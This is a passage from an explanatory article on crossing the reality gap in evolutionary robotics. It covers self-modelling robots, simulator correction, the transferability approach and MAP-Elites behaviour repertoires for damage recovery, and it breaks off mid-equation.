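Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson applied the method to a physical robot in 2006. The robot had four legs, eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors, but no built-in description of how its parts fitted together. It had to infer a self-model, a simulation of its own body, from its movements and sensor readings. The candidate self-models could connect eight limbs in any flat arrangement, including chains and branching trees.

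The robot began with a random movement. The software then evolved 15 candidate self-models that might explain the sensor readings and searched for the movement for which their predictions differed most. The robot performed this movement, and the cycle repeated. After 16 movements, the software evolved a walking gait in the best self-model.

The team compared this procedure with two others that used random movements. In one, the robot performed all 16 movements before the software built any models. In the other, the software updated its models after each random movement. All three procedures used the same number of physical movements and roughly the same amount of computation. The team ran each one 30 times before the robot was damaged and 30 times afterward.

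| Result | Random movements, models built at the end | Random movements, models updated each time | Movements chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct body plan found | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean error of the model before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

The difference in the number of correct body plans could be due to chance. The differences in mean error are much clearer, at about four standard errors or more. As in the problem with strings, updating the models after every random movement helped little or not at all before the robot was damaged.

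Even with chosen movements, the software found the wrong body plan in 17 of 30 experiments. The robot can't check its plan directly, but the team found that self-models tended to be more accurate when they agreed with one another. Disagreement and error had a moderate rank correlation of 0.425. The team therefore picked the experiment whose models agreed most and used its best model for walking. Each experiment needed only 16 movements, but choosing among 30 experiments took 480. A robot that stopped after one experiment would have had a less than even chance of finding the right body plan.

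The team evolved gaits in the selected model 30 times and ran all 30 winners on the robot, along with 30 random movement patterns for comparison. Unlike the random patterns, the evolved gaits showed a clear trend of forward motion. This was zero-shot transfer, but the distances the robot covered still differed from the predicted ones. The team thought the likely causes included friction and symmetrical postures, in which a tiny disturbance can decide which way the body moves.

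The experiment shows that an inferred self-model can be good enough for walking, but random movement is an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with gaits evolved in a carefully hand-built simulator of the same robot would have shown how much performance was lost by using an inferred model instead. The team reported discrepancies between predicted and actual movement, but no gait that exploited a flaw in the self-model.

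The team then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed the cycle with its previous best model, inferred that the leg had become shorter and evolved a different gait that moved it forward again. The inferred length was off by 2.2 cm on average, a little over a fifth of the true remaining length of 9.7 cm. This problem was easier than inferring the whole body, because the team kept the body plan fixed and allowed only the sizes of the limbs to change. The robot therefore could not have identified a failed motor or a bent joint.

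Bongard told Scientific American that testing only a few movements is important because a damaged planetary rover cannot try hundreds of thousands of them without risking further damage or a fall off a cliff. With other methods, a damaged robot chooses from behaviours stored in advance, without first diagnosing the damage.

Bongard later used the self-modelling approach to let a robot build a physical simulation of its surroundings, in *Synthesizing Physically-Realistic Environmental Models from Robot Exploration* (2007). *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (Bongard, 2009) showed that several physical four-legged robots with similar bodies could complete their self-models faster by sharing them.

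### Back to Reality on robot dogs

Researchers in Chile developed another version of the loop for the AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog, which university teams used in robot football. Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar thought that no existing AIBO simulator represented both the appearance and the physics of the game very accurately, so they built UCHILSIM. They believed that complex behaviours would transfer to the robot if the simulator was accurate enough.

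They corrected it with Back to Reality, a method in which the robot's behaviour and the simulator evolve together. The only feedback it uses is the difference between a behaviour's fitness in simulation and its fitness on the robot (Zagal Montealegre and Ruiz del Solar, 2007). If a simulated gait is faster than the real one, for example, the algorithm searches for simulator settings that reduce the difference. Because it does not need to match sensor recordings over time, it avoids the problem that Bongard and Lipson solved with rolling averages.

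They applied the method to walking and to kicking a ball. The kick had four postures, for starting, building up energy, striking the ball and following through. Each posture had 25 parameters, six for each leg and one for the speed of the joints, so the whole kick had 100. A genetic algorithm searched for settings that sent the ball far. Both behaviours developed successfully and transferred continually to the physical AIBO as the simulator changed.

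A fitness score contains much less information than a sensor recording. Suppose a gait's speed equals the grip of the feet multiplied by the strength of the motors. A simulator with a grip of 0.8 and a strength of 0.5 predicts a speed of 0.4, and so does one with a grip of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8. One measured speed cannot distinguish between them, but the speed of another gait that depends more on grip could. Identifying a simulator's errors from fitness scores therefore requires testing several different behaviours.

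Simulator settings that work for one gait may not work for a gait that evolves later. A 2008 project on a simulated AIBO used a more general procedure with several stages, which fitted both the behaviour of the motors and their interaction with the environment. Separating the two makes it harder for an error in the simulated floor, for instance, to hide an error in the motors.

The loop can also improve a behaviour that already works. In 2013, a team applied a similar method, grounded simulation learning, to the Nao, a small humanoid robot. They started with a stable, hand-coded walk, optimized it in simulation, tested the result on the robot, and used machine learning to bring the simulator closer to the measurements. Four rounds of this increased the walking speed by more than 25%. Starting from a working walk probably made the problem easier, because the search could begin with movements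 the robot already performed.

### Errors that correction can leave behind

Researchers decide in advance which features of the simulator the algorithm may change. In their experiment with masses and sensor delays, Bongard and Lipson assumed that the target differed from the simulator only in those features. They tested this assumption in the damage experiments, which included three problems, out of 13, that no candidate could describe exactly. Performance improved significantly in one of those three and in nine of the other ten. An approximate description can therefore help, but three cases are too few to show how often.

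*The Reality Gap in Robotics* distinguishes wrong parameters from physical effects that a simulator leaves out. Fitting can correct a wrong value for friction or mass, but neither fitting nor randomization can add an effect for which the simulator has no equation. The survey's example is the battery, whose voltage drops when joints accelerate quickly, making the motors weaker. Most simulators do not model this.

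A fitting algorithm may hide such an omission by changing something else. If a robot walks more slowly than predicted because its battery is weak, the algorithm could make the simulated body heavier. The new simulator might then predict that gait correctly. But a heavier body also presses harder on the floor, so the simulator would overestimate the grip of the feet. A later search could exploit this new error by finding a gait that depends on the extra grip.

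Bongard and Lipson distinguish between a model that only reproduces a system's outputs and one that also has the right internal structure. Their experiment with inaccurate masses showed that a robot can walk with either kind of model. The right structure matters more when the robot has to do something new, or when researchers want to know which part has broken.

The choice of physical tests also limits what correction can achieve. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* defines the error in a simulator's physics as

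*G* = *E*[*D*(*T*ₛᵢₘ(· | *s*, *a*) ‖ *T*ᵣₑₐₗ(· | *s*, *a*))],

where *s* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* is a command, and *T* gives the probabilities of what happens next. *D* measures the difference between the simulated and real probabilities, and *E* is the average over states and commands that occur on the real robot. The average contains no information about situations that never occur. If the tests include only slow walking, *G* can be almost zero while the simulator is completely wrong about jumping. Evolution can then select a jump that works only in simulation.

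The loop can deal with this because the next winner is tested on the robot. Selecting tests by performance, as in Bongard and Lipson's robot experiments, helps because it checks the behaviours that evolution currently favours, which are the most likely to contain an exploit. Tests chosen because the candidate simulators disagree about them can miss an exploit if every simulator has the same flaw, like the hard floor in the example above.

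The number of corrections then depends on the number of separate flaws. In the earlier illustration, a search of 60,000 candidates contained about 60 exploits. If the exploits all came from four flaws, and each correction fully removed one flaw, four physical tests would be enough for an ordinary controller to win. If each exploit came from a different flaw, the loop would need about 60 tests. Both numbers are small compared with 60,000 physical evaluations. But if the algorithm cannot change the setting responsible for a flaw, the same exploit can win every time.

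A finite number of tests cannot guarantee that a simulator has no flaws left. An algorithm that produced a perfect simulator would also be at least as hard to design as one that directly learned the best behaviour. For these reasons, some researchers leave the simulator unchanged and instead learn which behaviours it predicts badly.

### Fitting simulators in current robot learning

Real-to-sim transfer is now a common name for using real measurements to build or improve a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* lists this technique, along with domain randomization, among those that have helped many systems cross the gap.

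Researchers can combine fitting and randomization by using data from the robot to decide which parameter values are plausible, instead of choosing the random ranges by hand. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a method that fits a distribution of simulator settings to existing data and then trains the policy across that distribution. In the example with grip and motor strength, the distribution could include both explanations of the measured speed, so the policy would have to work under each of them. Unlike the estimation-exploration algorithm, however, a method that relies on existing data cannot have the robot make the movement that would distinguish between the explanations.

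Researchers also have to decide what a corrected simulator should be good at. Bongard and Lipson mentioned a branch of control engineering in which a model needs to be correct only as far as it helps produce a useful controller. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* follows the same principle by adjusting the simulator directly for the result that matters, the robot's performance. Researchers can check a simulator fitted to sensor readings by comparing its predictions with new measurements. They lose this check when they fit a simulator only for performance, because it may have unrealistic settings that happen to produce good policies for a particular task.

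## Penalizing behaviours that the simulator predicts badly

Correcting a simulator helps only if one of its settings can remove the error. The transferability approach, which Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux first published in 2010, leaves the simulator unchanged. It uses a few tests on the robot to learn which simulated behaviours match reality. Evolution then favours controllers that score well in simulation and whose behaviour the simulator probably predicts correctly.

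The idea comes from ordinary engineering practice. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2012) point out in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools are inaccurate and avoid designs that depend on those parts. An evolutionary algorithm has no information about these inaccuracies and nothing to steer it away from badly modelled effects that raise the score.

The approach assumes that a simulator can be accurate for some behaviours and inaccurate for others. Mouret and colleagues think this holds for many physical systems, because physicists have studied the motion of rigid bodies since the 17th century. If every useful behaviour depended on something the simulator got wrong, the approach could return only a poor behaviour.

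### Two maps of the same gaits

They tested the assumption on a small four-legged robot built from a Bioloid kit, with two motorized joints in each leg. Only two numbers between 0 and 1, *p*₁ and *p*₂, defined its gait. The commanded angle of joint *i* at time *t* was

α(*i*, *t*) = 75° · dir(*i*) · *p*₁ − 75° · *p*₂ · sin(2π*t* − φ(*i*)).

The first term sets the angle around which the joint swings, and the second sets the size of the swing. The value of dir(*i*) is 1 for one diagonal pair of legs and −1 for the other, so the two pairs bend in opposite directions. The phase φ(*i*) puts the lower joint of each leg a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. The software limited commands to 75° in either direction. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds, and a motion capture system tracked the real robot.

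The team first evolved gaits in simulation alone and ran the winners on the robot. Over ten runs, the winners covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm in reality, 68% less. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation but 425 mm in reality, larger than the mean real distance, so winners that looked almost equally good in simulation performed very differently on the robot.

Because there were only two parameters, the team could map the whole range of gaits, which is impossible for most robots. They tested 5,500 combinations of *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the physical robot and interpolated the rest. At ten seconds each, the tests alone amount to about 15 hours of walking. The team also ran 5,500 tests in simulation. As far as they knew, nobody had mapped the fitness of a real robot and its simulation in this way before.

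The simulated map has four main peaks. The real map is noisier but simpler, and seems to have only one important peak. Both contain a large area of poor gaits. The areas of good gaits overlap only in one small zone, around one of the simulated peaks. In one corner of the map, gaits do very well in simulation and very badly on the robot, so a search that ends there produces a large reality gap.

Even so, many gaits in the overlapping zone covered more than 900 mm in both simulation and reality, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. They also looked similar in both. Nothing in an unrestricted search favoured this zone over the corner where gaits failed.

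Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two weaknesses in simulations of legged robots. Contact models do not predict slipping accurately, and small errors have large effects on gaits that keep the robot off balance. They did not trace any single winning gait to a particular flaw, but the map shows a whole region of gaits that work only in simulation. A simulator exploit would appear as such a region, which is stronger evidence of an exploit than the speed that the QuadraTot gaits lost.

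### Measuring and predicting the mismatch

A transferability function scores every possible controller on how well its simulation matches reality. The simplest of several ways to measure the match is to compare the distance the robot covers in simulation and in reality. This can miss large errors, because a robot that curves left in simulation and right in reality may cover the same distance in both.

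For their experiments, Mouret and colleagues compared the whole path of the robot's centre. The disparity of a controller *c* is

*D*(*c*) = Σₜ ‖*x*ₛᵢₘ(*t*) − *x*ᵣₑₐₗ(*t*)‖²,

where *x*(*t*) is the position of the centre at time *t*. A low disparity means high transferability. The maps based on distances and on paths agreed about the corner where gaits failed, and both showed that much of another high-scoring area transferred well.

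This measure penalizes fast gaits more than slow ones. Suppose a robot walks in a straight line, 10% slower than the simulator predicts. After *t* seconds at a simulated speed *v*, its real and simulated positions differ by 0.1*vt*, so the squared difference is proportional to *v*². Doubling the speed quadruples the disparity, although the relative error is still 10%. A robot that stands still both in simulation and in reality has a disparity of zero.

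Calculating the disparity requires a physical test, so the algorithm has to predict it for almost every candidate. It bases its predictions on behaviour descriptors, a few numbers that summarize what the controller does in simulation. For the quadruped, these were the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the direction the robot faced at the end. The algorithm can therefore predict whether a behaviour will look similar in reality without comparing genotypes, which is hard to do directly for controllers such as neural networks.

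The team made the predictions by inverse distance weighting, which averages the measured disparities and gives more weight to tests with similar descriptors. In its common form, the predicted disparity of a candidate with descriptors *b* is

*D̂*(*b*) = Σᵢ *wᵢDᵢ* / Σᵢ *wᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = 1/‖*b* − *bᵢ*‖²,

where *bᵢ* and *Dᵢ* are the descriptors and measured disparity of the *i*th tested controller.

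The following example has invented numbers and uses only one descriptor, the average height of the robot's centre. Three gaits have already run on the robot. Gaits with heights of 10 and 12 cm had disparities of 5 and 8, and a bouncing gait with a height of 20 cm had a disparity of 80. A new gait has a height of 11 cm, so it is 1, 1 and 9 cm away from the tested gaits. The weights are 1, 1 and 1/81, and the predicted disparity is

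(5 + 8 + 80/81) / (1 + 1 + 1/81) ≈ 7.

A gait with a height of 18 cm is closest to the bouncing gait, and its predicted disparity is 69. The algorithm can therefore treat it as unreliable without testing it.

### Selecting for two goals

Evolution then has two goals, a high score in simulation and a low predicted disparity. Neither is sufficient alone, since selection for speed leads to gaits that fail on the robot and selection for low disparity could lead to a robot that stands still. Suppose a population contains four gaits (the numbers are again invented):

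| Gait | Distance in simulation | Predicted disparity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 mm | 80 |
| B | 1,000 mm | 10 |
| C | 900 mm | 20 |
| D | 400 mm | 2 |

B is better than C on both counts, so there is no reason to keep C. No gait beats A, B or D on both. The researchers used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for problems with several goals, which favours such unbeaten candidates and is designed to keep them spread out. After the run, they set a limit on the predicted disparity and took the fastest gait within it. A limit of 15 would select B, while a limit of 5 would select the much slower D.

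The simpler alternative is to subtract a penalty for disparity from the fitness, but then researchers have to decide before the search how many millimetres of distance a unit of disparity is worth. Selecting for distance and low disparity as separate goals postpones that decision. It also keeps some slow, reliable gaits in the population, so the search can continue from them if a physical test shows that a fast gait does not work.

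The team ran a few physical tests at the start and then tested one member of the population every 20 generations, choosing the one that differed most from the others. Running all the tests before the search would have been simpler, but many would have been on gaits that the search never reached. Testing during the search let the team test better gaits as the population improved. A run had a population of 40 and lasted 200 generations, so it needed roughly 8,000 evaluations in simulation but only about ten on the robot.

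### The comparison on the quadruped

Mouret and colleagues compared the approach with four alternatives, with at least ten runs of each:

| Method | Physical tests per run | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution in simulation only | None during the search | 411 mm on average, compared with 1,294 mm in simulation |
| Evolution in simulation, then local search on the robot | 10 search steps | Significantly farther than simulation only, but much less far than the transferability approach |
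| Surrogate model of fitness | About 10 | Farther than simulation only, but not significantly farther than evolution on the robot |
| Evolution on the robot only | 20 | Less far than the transferability approach |
| Transferability approach | About 10 | The farthest of all, and close to the simulated distance |

The advantage of the transferability approach was statistically significant (*p* ≤ 0.006), and the approach needed only about half as many physical tests as evolution on the robot. However, the search on the robot was very small, with five generations of four gaits. It is unclear how well direct evolution would have done with the 64 evaluations per run that Nygaard and colleagues made on their quadruped.

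Local search started from the simulated winner and adjusted it in small steps on the robot. This resembles the extra generations that repaired the Khepera controllers, but those controllers could already nearly do the task. A quadruped gait from the wrong part of the map is far from any gait that works well on the real robot, and ten small steps are probably too few to reach one.

None of the alternatives followed Jakobi's recommendation to vary the simulator at random, so this comparison does not show which of the two ideas works better for legged robots. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary, a choice they consider hard for a walking robot.

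### Why failure can be easier to predict than fitness

Mouret and colleagues give two reasons for using a few physical tests to predict the simulator's errors rather than how far the real robot will walk. Predicting the distance directly, with a surrogate model of fitness, seems more natural because distance is what the researchers want.

A surrogate model is itself a simulator of the robot, and a much cruder one than physics software. To predict distance travelled from a gait's settings, it would have to learn the effects of rigid-body physics from a handful of tests. Its predictions would be wrong in places, and evolution could exploit those errors too. The transferability approach keeps the physics software, which already models these effects, and learns only where its predictions are unreliable.

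The other reason is that simple rules can often identify the simulator's failures. Height alone can identify a robot that leaps unrealistically high when its feet hit the ground, and frequency can identify a gait with very fast leg movements. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis add the example of a simulator without aerodynamics. It cannot learn to model air from 20 experiments, but 20 may be enough to show which behaviours air affects.

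If gaits transfer below a certain frequency and fail above it, and the possible frequencies run from 0 to 5 Hz, ten evenly spaced tests would locate the limit to within half a hertz. But ten tests spread evenly over all combinations of *p*₁ and *p*₂ would lie about a third of the map's width apart, and a surrogate model could easily miss a narrow peak between them.

The quadruped results support this argument only partly. One of the two surrogate models used inverse distance weighting, the same technique that the transferability approach used to predict disparity, and did worse than that approach. But the transferability approach also had the simulator's estimate of each gait's distance, and its predictions used descriptors taken from the simulation. The comparison therefore shows that a simulator plus a map of its errors can beat a small surrogate model, but not that disparity is easier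 to predict than distance when both predictions use the same information.

Failure is not always easy to predict either. Whether a foot slips may depend on its exact angle and load at contact. A simple rule based on gait height or frequency will not separate two gaits that look almost identical but differ in these details.

### The best gaits that the method missed

The best gaits in both maps covered about 1,500 mm, and the transferability approach found neither the best simulated gait nor the best real one. Mouret and colleagues had expected this compromise. They say the best simulated gaits are often highly dynamic and dependent on unrealistic effects, and they expect the best real gaits to be finely tuned to the real robot as well.

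Disparity adds to the problem because it ignores the direction of an error. If the simulator predicts 600 mm for a gait that actually covers 1,400 mm, the gait's disparity is high, and the algorithm avoids it just as it would avoid one that covers 1,400 mm in simulation and 600 mm in reality. The low simulated score also counts against it. The search therefore almost always overlooks gaits that the simulator underrates, even after one of them has done well in a physical test.

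An algorithm could instead learn the signed error and add it to the simulated distance. It could then take advantage of gaits that walk farther in reality than in simulation, but it would face the same difficulty as a surrogate model, because it would need to predict the size and direction of the error rather than just where the simulator is unreliable. With ten tests, it may be reasonable to give up the best gait for a good one that works. A team that could run hundreds of tests would have less reason to do so.

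### A wheeled robot and other walkers

The team repeated the comparison on the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, in a task modelled on Jakobi's T-maze. The simulator, Fastsim, represents the robot in two dimensions and calculates its movement from its wheel speeds, without any forces. Mouret and colleagues report results similar to those on the quadruped. The approach therefore does not depend on the particular errors that affect legged robots, since an e-puck has no feet that slip and cannot fall over.

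The quadruped's gait had only two parameters, and Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the problem was simple, with many good solutions. Later work applied the transferability approach to harder robots. According to *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), it had by then produced walking controllers for two-, four- and six-legged robots, with no more than 25 physical tests each. The six-legged robot used it to recover from damage.

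The two-legged robot was DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid. In *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues (2013) used the approach to tune its walk. This is difficult because small irregularities in the walking pattern easily make a humanoid fall. The robot's controller generated rhythmic movements using a method inspired by animal nervous systems. The algorithm optimized predicted transferability alongside several measures of walking quality calculated only in simulation.

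More parameters do not necessarily require more physical tests, because the algorithm compares candidates by their descriptors, not their genotypes. A neural network with hundreds of connections can have the same three descriptors as the two-parameter gait. The number of descriptors matters more. If each descriptor can be low, medium or high, three descriptors give 27 combinations, and ten tests cover at most ten of them. Six descriptors give 729 combinations.

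### Exploits that the tests can miss

With only a few descriptors, researchers have to choose them well. The average height of the robot's centre helps them detect a robot that leaps or "explodes", but is little help in detecting feet that slide in a way no real floor allows. Suppose a sliding gait and a non-sliding one have nearly the same distance, height and final direction in simulation, and that physical tests give them disparities of 80 and 5. Any new gait with descriptors halfway between theirs gets a predicted disparity of 42.5. The algorithm then penalizes non-sliding gaits of this type too heavily and sliding ones too lightly, and more tests of the same two kinds would not help. Adding a descriptor for foot movement would help, but researchers would first have to suspect sliding.

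The designer of a minimal simulation faces a similar problem, since evolution can exploit any implementation aspect the designer overlooks. The transferability approach requires somewhat less foresight, because researchers need to choose measurements that will reveal a failure but do not have to know which part of the simulator causes it.

Inverse distance weighting is also weak at predicting the disparity of behaviours unlike any that have been tested. Its prediction is an average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest disparities measured so far. In the example with one descriptor, consider a robot that leaps so high that its average height is 60 cm. The simulator's error is probably even larger for this gait than for the bouncing gait at 20 cm. But the three tested gaits are all so far from this one that their weights are fairly similar, and the predicted disparity is only 38,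 compared with 69 for the gait at 18 cm.

A disparity of 38 would still exceed a limit of 15. But the leap becomes dangerous if the physical tests have gone well so far. If the gait at 20 cm had a measured disparity of 11 instead of 80, the predicted disparity of the leap would lie between 5 and 11, and the algorithm would accept it. A run of successful tests can therefore lead the algorithm to accept behaviours for which the simulator has not been checked against the robot.

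The way the algorithm chooses physical tests provides some protection against exploits. A new exploit probably looks different from the rest of the population, so the algorithm is likely to test it next, and a bad result lowers the predicted transferability of everything similar. But tests take place only every 20 generations. An exploit can go undetected if it appears after the final test, or if it has already spread through so much of the population that it no longer stands out. Running the final winner on the robot before accepting it would reveal the failure but not supply a replacement.

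The search can also select candidates for favourable errors in their predicted disparity, just as it does for errors in their simulated score. Among some 8,000 candidates, several will have a predicted disparity that is much too low, and a fast gait with this error will look good on both speed and disparity. Random variation in the tests adds to the errors. The real map of the quadruped was noisier than the simulated one, and inverse distance weighting reproduces every measured value exactly, so one stumble can make the predicted disparity too high for a whole group of good gaits.

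Some other statistical methods would handle unfamiliar behaviours better. Kriging, for example, also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the tested behaviours. An algorithm could add this uncertainty to the predicted disparity and so avoid a leap unlike anything tested. Mouret and colleagues used Kriging in their comparison, but only for a surrogate model of fitness. They describe their choice of technique as one of several arbitrary decisions and call for more work on it.

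If all the exploits that come from one simulator flaw have similar descriptors, a single test can steer the search away from all of them. Correcting the simulator could also take as little as one test per flaw, but only if the simulator had a setting for each flaw. The transferability approach needs no such settings, but it also loses any good behaviours in the regions it learns to avoid.

### Simulators that report their own confidence

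By 2017, Mouret's group had tried three physics libraries, ODE, Bullet and Dart, and had built its own simulators on top of them. None made the simulations noticeably more accurate, and all of them had a reality gap. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis concluded that evolution needs simulators that start quickly, run fast and stay stable when the search pushes them to their limits. Speed matters because an evolutionary algorithm may run millions of simulations, often in parallel. Other users of simulators have different needs, since mechanical engineers can wait for a slow, accurate calculation and video games need only look right.

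They therefore proposed simulators that return both a predicted fitness and a level of confidence in it. Confidence would be low for a gait that is very dynamic or depends heavily on friction, and high for a slow, stable gait. Evolution could then optimize confidence as a second goal, as it does with predicted transferability.

They suggested two ways of estimating it. In the first, the software runs each candidate several times with different settings, such as friction levels, and measures how much the results vary. Suppose a fast gait covers 200, 600, 1,300, 900 and 400 mm at five friction levels, and a steadier one covers 600, 650, 700, 680 and 620 mm. Selection on the average would prefer the fast gait, at 680 mm to 650 mm. If the simulator also reported the standard deviations, about 390 and 37 mm, it would show that the fast gait's score is much less dependable.

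This method needs no physical tests, but it has the same limit as domain randomization. If every version of the simulator lets feet slide in the same unrealistic way, the results will agree and the software will assign high confidence to a behaviour that exploits this error. The method also multiplies computing time by the number of versions.

The other suggestion was an online database in which researchers record what a simulator predicted and what the real robot did. Real results could reveal flaws that all versions of a simulator share, and no single laboratory would have to run all the tests. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis note that the database would need enough users of the same simulator. The records would also mix the simulator's errors with differences between robots, which were large even between the two copies of QuadraTot.

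### Measures of mismatch in recent robot learning

Several recent methods measure or predict a simulator's errors, but most do so for purposes other than penalizing behaviours. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes three measures of how faithfully a policy transfers. The first is the squared difference between the policy's success rates in simulation and in reality. The second, trajectory divergence, compares the paths of several simulated runs with those of several real ones. It resembles the disparity used for the quadruped, but the repeated runs make it easier to tell a systematic error from random variation. The third uses the policy's success rate in simulation to estimate the probability that its real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. All three assess a policy after training, so they do not influence which policy the training finds.

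*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, which also evaluates finished policies. Experimenters create simulated copies of many real set-ups, each with its own objects, lighting and starting position. They run the policy in all the copies and in a random selection of the real set-ups. They use the paired results to measure the simulator's error, so a few real trials can make many simulated ones more informative. SureSim selects its real trials at random to obtain a fair estimate, whereas the transferability approach tests unusual candidates to find the simulator's weak points.

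Other methods account for the mismatch during training. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns to estimate the size of the gap while the policy trains, and tries to reduce its effect. *Learning When to Stop* mentions a 2020 method that is even closer to the transferability approach. A classifier learns to distinguish simulated movements from real ones. If it easily identifies a movement as simulated, the simulator probably models that movement badly, so the algorithm reduces the policy's reward for using it. This penalty applies to single steps, whereas disparity is measured over a whole gait. However, the algorithm needs continued access to the real system during training, which is much more demanding than ten tests.

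The strength of such a penalty is hard to choose. In experiments with learned simulators of a four-legged robot, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that a penalty for uncertain predictions led some policies to end the trial early instead of walking.

Researchers can also use the location of the errors to repair the simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat the problem as a game between a learned simulator and an opponent that looks for policies on which the simulator is most wrong. They prove that finding the worst policy is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error. Their algorithm then collects new data in the situations that policy leads to. In their experiments, this reduced prediction errors by a factor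 of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most. Repair can make good behaviours in those regions usable again, whereas the transferability approach would have abandoned them. But the simulator must be flexible enough to learn the missing effect, and the method seeks out the behaviours that the simulator predicts worst, which on a physical robot may include falls and collisions.

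## Libraries of simulated behaviours tested by trial and error on a damaged robot

An evolutionary search in simulation usually produces one controller, so there is no replacement if it fails on the robot. A behavioural repertoire instead stores many different behaviours that all do well in simulation, and the robot tries a few of them to find one that works. Researchers then don't need to know beforehand which simulated scores are wrong.

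This approach was developed mainly for robots that break. Recovering from damage is a severe case of crossing the reality gap, because a simulator of the intact robot overrates every gait that depends on a leg the real robot has lost, just as a flawed simulator overrates gaits that depend on its flaws.

### Evolving a new gait after the damage

*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) applied the transferability approach to damaged robots. With T-Resilience, the robot carries a simulator of its undamaged body and does not rebuild this self-model after an injury. It learns which gaits behave differently on the damaged body than in simulation, and evolution avoids them. If a leg breaks, for example, gaits that keep that leg off the ground should still match the simulation.

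The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 24 parameters defined its gait. Evolution ran in simulation for 1,000 generations with a population of 100. Every 40 generations the robot tried a randomly chosen gait for three seconds, which made 25 physical tests per run. A camera on the robot and mapping software estimated how far it had moved.

The team tested the robot intact and with five kinds of damage, with five runs each. A hand-designed gait covered 78 cm in three seconds on the intact robot but at most 26 cm on the damaged one. With T-Resilience, the damaged robot covered a median of 30 to 65 cm, depending on the type of damage. Given the same number of tests, the other learning methods produced slower gaits in every case, although the advantage over local search could be due to chance when the robot had lost a hind leg. The team's version of Bongard's self-modelling method found no working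 gait, either because it inferred the wrong body or because a gait that worked in the self-model failed on the robot.

Although local search ran entirely on the real robot, it also found an exploit. Several of its gaits made the mapping software greatly overestimate the distance the robot covered. T-Resilience avoided such gaits because their measured distance disagreed with the simulator's prediction.

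T-Resilience did worst after the loss of a hind leg. About half of the 25 tests tipped the robot over, and the software ignored those tests, so it had little information to learn from. The method also took about 19 minutes, because evolution began only after the damage.

### How MAP-Elites fills a repertoire

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, moved the long search to before the damage. The final version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2015. They filled the repertoire with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in more detail. It works as follows:

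1. The designer chooses a score and a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that say what kind of behaviour a controller produces. The algorithm divides the range of each number into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
2. The algorithm generates some random controllers, simulates each one and places it in the cell that matches its descriptor. If two controllers fall into the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score.
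3. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the controller there, changes the copy slightly and simulates it.
4. It places the new controller by the same rule, often in a different cell from its parent, and returns to step 3.

For a six-legged robot similar to the earlier one, Cully and colleagues described each gait by the proportion of time that each leg touched the ground. They rounded each proportion to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Each gait had 36 parameters and was scored by the distance the robot walked in five seconds. Building one repertoire took 40 million simulations, or about two weeks on a 16-core computer. It contained roughly 13,000 gaits, one per cell, and the other cells stayed empty. Mouret and Clune explain that a cell can stay empty because no controller produces that kind of behaviour or because the search fails to find one.

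After 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 cells with gaits averaging 0.22 m/s, while random sampling had filled 8,600 cells with gaits averaging 0.06 m/s. Cully and colleagues attribute the difference to similarities between good gaits, which mean that a small change to one good gait often produces a good gait of another kind.

The grid also limits how far an exploit can spread. The descendants of one exploit can take over the whole population in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, whereas in MAP-Elites they can take over only the cells they fall into, so a slower gait with a different descriptor survives.

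### Choosing the next trial

Cully and colleagues call the complete method Intelligent Trial and Error. When the robot's performance drops by more than a set amount, it begins testing gaits from the repertoire. It starts from the simulated speeds and corrects them with a Gaussian process, the statistical model behind Kriging. The model predicts a speed and an uncertainty for every gait, on the assumption that gaits with similar descriptors have similar errors.

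Let *s*(*x*) be the simulated score of gait *x*. If the robot has tested only gait *a* and measured a score of *r*(*a*), the corrected prediction and its uncertainty are

μ(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *k*(*x*, *a*)[*r*(*a*) − *s*(*a*)] and σ²(*x*) = 1 − *k*(*x*, *a*)²,

apart from a very small allowance for measurement noise. The similarity *k* depends on the distance *d* between the two descriptors:

*k* = (1 + *u* + *u*²/3)*e*⁻ᵘ, with *u* = √5*d*/ρ.

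The team set ρ to 0.4. With a much lower value, one trial would tell the robot almost nothing about other gaits. With a much higher one, it would change the predictions for most of the repertoire, and the robot might miss good gaits. After several trials, the prediction becomes

μ(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**r** − **s**),

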